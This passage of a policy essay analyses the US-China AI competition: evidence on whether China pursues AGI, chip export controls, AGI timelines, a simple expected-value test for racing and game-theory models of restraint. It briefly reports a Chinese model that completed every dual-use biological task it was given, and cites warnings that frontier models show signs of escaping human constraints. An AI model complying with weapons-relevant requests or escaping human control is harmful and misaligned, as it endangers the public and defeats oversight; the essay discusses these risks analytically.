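Toner was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI. Their main reason was that preparation may not stop every attack, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.

This reply is much stronger for biology than for hacking. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes far longer. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable AI might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to watch for abilities that heavily favour the attacker and to prepare ways to restrict them. Toner admits that preparation may fail if AI advances very quickly, and she supports short delays. But she objects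 to a permanent system of control, which she thinks would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

The delay may already be ending. Toner thought in 2025 that it was time to prepare for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on biological tasks and did not refuse any of the dual-use tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

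To stop such releases, a government would need something to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, and that countries could enforce it only because bombs need enriched uranium. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the large data centre that trains the model, but the developers of the leading open-weight models are in China. The United States can make theft and distillation harder by itself, but it would need China's agreement to stop Chinese companies from publishing models with abilities that terrorists could use. China also has reason to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon.

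## Whether China is racing for AGI

A race strategy presumes a rival who is racing or soon will be. China is certainly competing with the United States in AI, but it could do that by selling cheap models and filling its factories with robots, without trying to build AGI first. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether it is trying, and each can mislead:

| Evidence | What would point to a race for AGI | How it could mislead |
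|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Leaders set a date for AGI, or call it decisive | Leaders can hide a goal |
| State money | Large funds for training frontier models | Money for chips also helps makers of phones, cars and weapons |
| Compute | The state gathers chips into a few enormous clusters | Companies build big clusters for ordinary products |
| Company aims | Labs put research ahead of paying customers | Founders talk about AGI to attract investors and staff |
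| Military programmes | Generals plan around AI that can outthink people | Armed forces want drones and target recognition anyway |

### Adoption first

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to get AI into manufacturing, science and many other fields. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The policy's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only commits China to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is also less loaded than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is close to Ding's view of how great powers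 rise.

Transformer also found no concerted government effort to centralise compute, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This funding gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lab that can't get enough chips may spend little however ambitious it is.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. But Sheehan also calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". A government can put adoption first and still care a great deal about who has the best models.

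### Laboratories that want AGI

It has become harder to maintain that China's labs are not serious about AGI, as many experts used to insist about both the labs and the government. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who describes himself as an outlier on this question, told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other labs discuss self-improving AI on earnings calls. Alibaba's chief executive had already announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

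Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post about Chinese views of AI. The post tentatively suggests that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. That difference matters because most arguments for a decisive advantage depend on AI far beyond human ability.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Qian suggests that each country's vision reflects its resources, since China has factories but too few chips and America has the opposite. If so, a Chinese effort to reach AGI might look to Americans like a robotics programme, and a lack of gigantic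 training clusters would be poor evidence that China was not pursuing AGI.

The Chinese government's clearest commitment is to making its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That shows how much Beijing wants independence, but a country would want its own chips even if it weren't pursuing AGI.

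There is little public evidence about China's military plans. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to China, according to a summary by the consultancy Trivium China (2026). He also pointed to the use of AI for intelligence, target recognition and combat in the war between America, Israel and Iran. These uses give China a strong reason to want military AI now, but none of them requires AGI.

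Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their models are only months behind the best American ones, but the Chinese government seems to want mostly other things from AI.

### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its writer produced with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, and others. In their account, American companies soon found the story useful:

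- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money, on the grounds that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China.
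- In 2021, Schmidt's commission called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

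Anthropic used the story of a race with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while David Sacks used it to argue for selling American chips abroad so that the world would run on American technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

This history is a good reason to distrust what companies say about China, but it is very weak evidence about China itself. Altman seems to have had no good evidence for a Chinese AGI project in 2017, but someone with a commercial interest in the claim could be right about one in 2026. Transformer has its own connections, and discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's views.

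### From the September summit to Shenzhen

Official Chinese language about AI changed during 2026. In July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). When American lab leaders called for a slowdown in September, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in the same newspaper, reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same dangers.

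American lawmakers and experts had hoped that Xi's three-day visit to Washington later that month would bring a breakthrough on AI, but Trump said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it". The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump ruled out closer cooperation, telling reporters on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

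On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. A government that thought a few months could decide the race would probably hesitate to put new rules on its own labs. But the effect on labs depends on what the law covers, because China could regulate public chatbots strictly and leave research alone.

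A stronger signal came on 16 November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. The writer warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet.

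The warning may mean less than it appears to. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The warning comes near the end of a long paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it recommends that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief. Still, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on the journal's website on 27 November, so it is unlikely to have been a slip.

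Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

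This went further than Trump had been willing to go in September. But neither leader accepted any limit on how capable an AI his country could build, and the United States tightened its chip controls that week.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that both build more weapons than either wanted. This can happen even when neither has hostile plans. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

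AI may fit both conditions. A data centre looks much the same whether people use it to serve customers or to design cyberweapons. And people who believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate all the others believe, rightly or wrongly, that the attacker has an extreme advantage.

American policy could help create the rival it was meant to counter. American officials fear that China will reach AGI first, so they cut off its supply of chips and announce that America must win. Chinese leaders conclude that America wants to keep their country weak, and perhaps that AGI is as important as Americans say. They spend more on chips and frontier models, and American officials take this as proof that they were right.

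Some evidence for this comes from China. Nathan Labenz spent two weeks talking to people there for a podcast series. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, he says that China learned from its "century of humiliation" by foreign powers that technological inferiority is dangerous, and that people there see the chip controls as an attempt to keep the country down. He names none of the people he met, and Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though he is sceptical of the controls Anthropic supports. The Qiushi essay also blames repeated export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers, which it says has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

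Talk of a race can also weaken advocates of caution in China. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published its plan for "Winning the AI Race". A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Labenz says nobody he met in China spoke of AI as a race, but some Chinese writers do. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an article on AI and world order, Zhou Li describes a constantly escalating race between models and a shrinking gap between China and America.

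What leaders say can matter too, because in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma each side holds back only if it thinks the other may do the same. When an American president says that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes", he gives Beijing a reason to doubt that the United States will hold back.

### Reaction or prior intent

China published its 2017 plan and raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019 for its national chip fund, all before the controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have caused these efforts. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI to a much longer habit of treating science as a way to develop the country and build up the state. China has also worked hard to lead in solar panels and batteries, which America never tried to keep from it.

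The chip fund's third round, in 2024, came after the controls and raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined. But the second round, before the controls, was already 47% bigger than the first, and the third was 69% bigger than the second. The controls may have sped up an effort that China would have made anyway.

Dates are much less helpful for explaining why Chinese companies pursue AGI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, so a Chinese founder who took up AGI in 2023 could have been responding to the controls or to ChatGPT.

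China's response when American pressure eases would be useful evidence. After Trump allowed China to buy H20 and H200 chips, it showed little interest in either. China may always have intended to replace American chips, or the controls may have permanently convinced it not to rely on them.

Internal documents would be the best evidence. If Chinese leaders decided to gather the country's compute into one AGI project and cited American plans as the reason, that would suggest they were reacting to America. A decision made before 2022 for reasons unrelated to America would suggest prior intent. No decision of either kind is public.

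### What each side makes of the evidence

Advocates of racing can make their case even if China isn't racing yet. Chhabra assumes that China's armed forces will get whatever its companies build, so ambitious companies are enough to cause concern. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to take AGI seriously eventually, and a country only months behind could quickly become a serious rival. These arguments are reasonable up to a point, but under them no sign of Chinese restraint could count against racing. They also leave out the possibility that American racing could itself lead the party to take AGI seriously.

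To sceptics such as Horowitz and Kahn, AI Plus suggests that Washington is preparing for the wrong contest. Panellists at a meeting of about 80 people, described by the Federation of American Scientists in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), also cautioned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race to AGI. They added that the difference between the two countries' approaches could itself increase the risk of miscalculation. The growing ambitions of Chinese labs count against the sceptics' view, though less so if those labs are wrong about AGI, as the sceptics think American labs are.

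People who think AGI is near and want a slowdown have the most to gain if China is not committed to racing. Thompson often hears people who admit they don't know much about China say that America cannot slow down because China won't. The Qiushi essay and Xi's remarks make that claim less certain. But a government that isn't racing may still refuse limits. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and expect to benefit from it. A country in that position might prefer to let America take the risks, and it would have little reason to sign a treaty that kept it in second place.

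### How much outsiders can see

Even American intelligence agencies have trouble finding out what China intends. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in a CIA journal, Victor (2024) writes that China has been a "hard target" for them since 1949. Everyone else depends on speeches, plans, company statements and the occasional leak. Official speeches are useful evidence because they influence what lower officials do. Sheehan, quoted by Labenz, says they give everyone below "something to cite". But a speech can't show what Xi says in private, and published plans usually leave out military secrets.

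Estimates of China's compute are too imprecise to rule out a hidden project. ChinaTalk's range for early 2026 was three million H100-equivalents wide, so a secret cluster of 300,000 could easily fall within the margin of error. A much larger one would be hard to hide, because it would need a lot of electricity and take chips from companies that already complain of a shortage. Public sources would therefore probably reveal a Chinese project on the scale that Aschenbrenner wants for America, though perhaps not until many months after Chinese leaders decided to start it.

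## Which strategy fits an uncertain date

Washington has to choose a chip policy without knowing when AGI will arrive, and the date determines how long chip controls have to work. Farrell concedes that if AGI is imminent, leaky controls might keep America ahead long enough. But Farrell writes that if AGI is a bad bet, much of the rationale for the strategy no longer holds.

### How long the controls have to last

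Suppose America has a 24-month lead, and the controls leak enough for China to close six months of the gap every year. If AGI arrives in two years, America gets there 12 months before China. If AGI takes four years, the lead is gone. To still have a 12-month lead after ten years, America would have to limit the loss to little more than one month a year.

America's actual lead is roughly 23 months in compute but perhaps six months in models. If the lead in models shrank by six months a year, it would disappear by the end of 2027. The lead in compute may shrink more slowly than in the example. If compute keeps doubling every nine months, America would still be about 14 months ahead in 2030 under Rhodium's loosest policy and with a successful Chinese chip industry. With strict controls and a struggling Chinese industry, it would be about 37 months ahead.

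CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think tank paper, even expects the controls to work better later. It argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips for a frontier model. By pooling legal, smuggled and domestically made chips, China could probably match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But a single model might need millions by 2030, and China would struggle to gather that many. The American lead could then shrink for a few years and grow again. This depends on compute needs continuing to rise and on China not finding another route. The paper points out that China came to dominate electric cars without first mastering petrol engines.

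*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the law and economics research centre ICLE, argues that the effect of withholding chips from China depends on when AI becomes transformative. If that happens within roughly two or three years, withholding them could limit how much advanced AI China can run, even if China copies the models. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chips by then. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in the brief, would therefore let China buy finished chips but tighten controls on the equipment for making them.

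The brief also describes a downside that could grow the longer the controls last. A war over Taiwan would probably wreck TSMC's factories, which gives China a reason not to start one. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from such a war.

Controls can also come too late. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that policies on where companies make chips take too long to matter if AGI is very near, and matter less than using AI well if AGI is far away. In the comments, Erich Grunewald replied that export controls work faster than new factories. He estimated that a 2025 change to export controls on chips could start to affect Chinese models in 2027, and a change to controls on chipmaking equipment around 2030. With the same delays, new chip controls at the end of 2026 would start to matter around the end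 of 2028, and new equipment controls around the end of 2031.

The post's author accepted that export controls probably do matter. Another commenter, who works on chip policy, thought they would matter most between 2025 and 2035, because China was unlikely to catch up much in chipmaking before then. In that case, tightening the controls now would help most if AGI arrived in the early 2030s. If it arrived in 2027, new rules would have little time to work, although the older ones would already have had their effect.

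### A simple test for racing

A rough way to combine these considerations is to race only if

*p* × *d* × *c* × *B* > *K* + *p* × *R*

- *p* is the chance that AGI arrives while the controls still hold.
- *d* is the chance that being first is decisive.
- *c* is the chance that the controls preserve the lead until then.
- *B* is the benefit of a decisive win.
- *K* is the certain cost of the strategy, such as lost sales, retaliation and neglected priorities.
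- *R* is the expected harm from the danger that racing adds if AGI arrives.

Suppose that *d* and *c* are both 0.5, *B* is 100 and *K* is 10. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance of AGI (*p*) | Added danger (*R*) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 15 | 15 | 19 | No |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 25 | No better than not racing |

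With no added danger, racing is worthwhile if *p*, the chance of AGI, is above 0.4. With an added danger of 15, racing only breaks even if AGI is certain. If the added danger is above 25, a higher chance of AGI makes racing a worse choice. Two people who agree that AGI is near can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how much danger it adds.

The other chances matter as much as the date. If *d* were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected gain could not exceed 10, so racing would fail the test even if AGI were certain to arrive and racing added no danger. AGI before 2029 is a serious possibility, a decisive win over a nuclear-armed rival looks doubtful, the controls have limited China's compute more than its models, and a close race could be very dangerous. But nobody can turn these judgements into reliable probabilities.

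The test also treats *c* as fixed, but the first example shows that it may fall every year. Suppose there is a 30% chance of AGI in the next two years, while *c* is 0.5, and another 30% chance in the two years after that, when *c* is only 0.2. With no added danger, the expected gain is 7.5 + 3 = 10.5, compared with 15 in the simple version, so racing now barely passes the test.

### What the test leaves out

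The test's biggest omission is the rival's response. If an American race persuades China to race too, *c* falls and *R* rises, so the decision the test was supposed to inform changes the test's own inputs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading company gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either racing or slowing down can be stable, so what each company expects of the other can decide the result.

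They also find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They model companies, but they think the results might also apply to America and China.

Deciding what counts as added danger is also difficult. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), an AGI that escapes control ruins both sides, whoever built it. Each side therefore counts the same disaster whether it deploys first or waits, so the disaster cancels out. In the test, *R* is then close to zero, however terrible the disaster. But Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and that second place is worth almost nothing. If American restraint would lead China to slow down, or give engineers time to make AGI safer, racing does add danger and *R* can be large.

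The test also treats racing as a single decision. Investors facing an uncertain and irreversible project often do best to wait until they know more. A government could also wait, but Tan points out that fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. The size of this effect depends on the country's lead. A country two years ahead can wait six months for better evidence, but one only three months ahead may not feel able to.

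### When restraint is easiest to sustain

The date of AGI affects cooperation as well as controls. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose steady or accelerated development in every round until one of them builds AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries care more about what they earn in the meantime, which can make steady development easier to sustain.

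Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and a country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates still has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, a gain worth 20. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 15, the net gain from accelerating alone is 5. Now suppose steady development is worth 1 more per round than accelerating alone, perhaps because customers prefer more reliable models. Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, neither country gains by accelerating alone if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, but both have an incentive to do so if it is 30%.

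That would make a distant date bad for controls but good for agreements. But this result is fragile, because companies often earn more by releasing models sooner, which encourages racing in the years before AGI too. The result is more robust if each country can see the other accelerate and accelerate in response.

Roussel and colleagues similarly find that countries in their model are more inclined to race when they are sure how much capability superintelligence requires. When they are less sure, no country can count on winning, and a pause is rational under a wider range of conditions. Officials who tell the public that AGI is certain to arrive by a particular year may therefore make restraint harder.

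### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" for Foreign Affairs in January 2026, a year after Sullivan left the White House. Sullivan and Feldman combine the possible answers to their three questions, about superintelligence, catching up and China's intentions, into eight worlds:

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What America should do |
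|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them, and explore mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead, and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Stay at the frontier while building defences against AI-enabled attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to prepare |
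| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest in research and industry for the long term, and keep export controls |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Get American systems into use abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete mainly on adoption, as countries did with 5G phone networks |

Officials should test each policy against the world they think most likely, then ask what it would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether they could reverse it if they turned out to be wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. The National Security Council would test American policy against them, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one to another.

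This is a useful way to expose hidden assumptions, especially coming from someone who helped design the original controls. But the framework leaves out the date. Superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 fall in the same row of the table, although controls that worked well for two years might be useless after nineteen. Some of the worlds are also unlikely to last. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if America reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost immediately, turning World 2 into World 1.

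"Catching up" can also refer to either models or compute. Chinese developers have matched American models within months, but China is much further behind in compute. Sullivan and Feldman's advice for World 3 depends on why catching up is easy. Export controls are nearly useless if China can make good chips of its own, but they can still delay it somewhat if it is copying or stealing models.

### The case for looser chip rules

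Brookings used this framework in February 2026 to defend Trump's decision to sell H200s to China. It associated the toughest controls with World 1, where superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and argued that America no longer seemed to be in that world. Its reasons were that gains from scaling appeared to have stalled, the leading models were becoming interchangeable, and Zhipu AI had built a model with good coding skills using only Chinese chips. If so, it argued, strict controls would keep American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

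METR's time horizons and OpenAI's mathematics results since then count strongly against the claim about scaling. By Brookings's own reasoning, the progress since February strengthens the case for strict controls. But the conditional part of the argument still deserves an answer, because progress could stall.

Brookings moves a little too fast from expecting no superintelligence to supporting chip sales. In World 5, where AI levels off but catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman still want export controls, because slowing a military rival is useful even without superintelligence. They expect the controls to offer much less only if catching up is also easy. Brookings's case for selling chips therefore depends as much on its evidence about Chinese chips as on its evidence about a plateau. The long delays in training DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware suggest that Huawei's chips were not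 yet good substitutes.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes the commercial argument too. China knows that Washington could cut off the chips again, so it will keep subsidising its own industry even while its companies buy from Nvidia. Few H200s have reached China, which fits this account. Looser rules might have created a lasting market if America had offered them before 2022, but they seem unlikely to restore China's trust now.

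### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, sorts people by the future they expect. Webster describes what each camp would have America do:

- **Sprinters** expect AGI imminently. They would build enormous data centres as fast as possible, hoard chips, actively hinder China's efforts and guard critical sites, including a mine in North Carolina that supplies very pure quartz for chipmaking.
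- **Marathoners** expect AI to change one industry after another. They would put more effort into running models cheaply than into training the best one, with smaller data centres near the users, more solar power and batteries, and close ties with India for its engineers.
- **Sceptics** think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. They would avoid overbuilding and spend more on ships and long-range weapons.

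Each camp can guard against being wrong, some more easily than others. Sprinters could share the cost with allies and put data centres in the Middle East, at the risk of giving Chinese companies access to the chips in them. Marathoners could prepare a site for a giant data centre without building it yet, while sceptics can do little except watch.

Webster chose the marathon "for now" in August 2025, partly because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. That reason is much weaker at the end of 2026. His argument that a marathon is more flexible has held up better. A country that has built power stations and trained engineers can speed up later, but one that cancelled submarines for a sprint can't get them back as easily.

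He also expects Beijing to act aggressively, perhaps violently, if a sprint for permanent dominance is under way. This belongs in *R*, and is a reason to prepare for a sprint without announcing one. Private companies are already sprinting. Webster puts private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, compared with $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research in the 2025 financial year. A government race would add secrecy, public money and pressure on China to this private effort.

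### What helps whenever AGI arrives

Some measures are worth having on almost any timeline, while others pay off only if the government guesses the date correctly:

| Measure | AGI by 2029 | AGI after 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases | Helps | Helps |
| Independent tests of what AI can do | Helps | Helps |
| A channel with China for AI incidents | Helps | Helps |
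| Better security at AI labs | Helps a great deal | Helps, though a stolen model soon goes out of date |
| More electricity and skilled immigrants | Helps the economy, but may bring AGI closer | Helps |
| Wider adoption of AI by government and industry | Helps somewhat | Helps a great deal |
| Strict controls on finished chips | Helps if they take effect in time | Helps less as Chinese chips improve |
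| Strict controls on chipmaking equipment | New rules come too late | Helps until China can make its own |
| New chip factories in America | Mostly too late | Helps |
| An emergency AGI project | Might preserve a lead, but adds the most danger | Wastes money and talent |

Winter-Levy found that nearly all the analysts and companies in the debate supported skilled immigration, science education, research funding and faster permits for clean energy. Webster adds that America should be careful about putting tariffs on AI equipment from its allies. These measures would be useful even if AGI never came. Farrell, drawing on the writer Dan Wang, worries that America could be in real trouble if AGI turned out to be a bust after China had spent the same years building the physical technologies of the future.

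Someone who fears losing control of AI should be more cautious about this consensus. Cheap power and more researchers help companies build AGI sooner, so they are safe choices only if a faster arrival is acceptable. Defences, independent tests and a channel for reporting incidents don't have that drawback, and tests also help a government work out which scenario it faces.

New factories are a poor choice for anyone who expects AGI soon. TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona, announced in May 2020, took about five years to produce chips. The belief that AGI is two years away is therefore the wrong argument for building such a factory, though the danger to Taiwan may still justify it.

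Among the measures that depend on when AGI arrives, a government unsure of the date should prefer those it can undo. It can approve a chip sale next year that it refuses today, but it can't recall a chip once it is in China. This favours keeping strict controls for now, although refusing sales also has a permanent effect, because it sends customers and experience to Huawei. An emergency AGI project would be much harder to undo, because China might respond to it and carry on after America had stopped.

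Winter-Levy describes another option, trading access to chips for concessions such as safety rules or inspections before Chinese production makes the offer worthless. That favours an early deal, but China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that older chips would no longer win many concessions, and offering better ones would give away more of the lead.

ICLE recommends controls that officials can adapt as the technology changes. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that shifting and inconsistent American policies have left companies in the supply chain deeply uncertain about what to plan for. Washington could reduce that uncertainty by announcing in advance what would make it change the rules. For example, it might tighten them if a leading lab no longer needed its human researchers, and loosen them if China could make enough high-bandwidth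 memory for all the AI chips it wanted.
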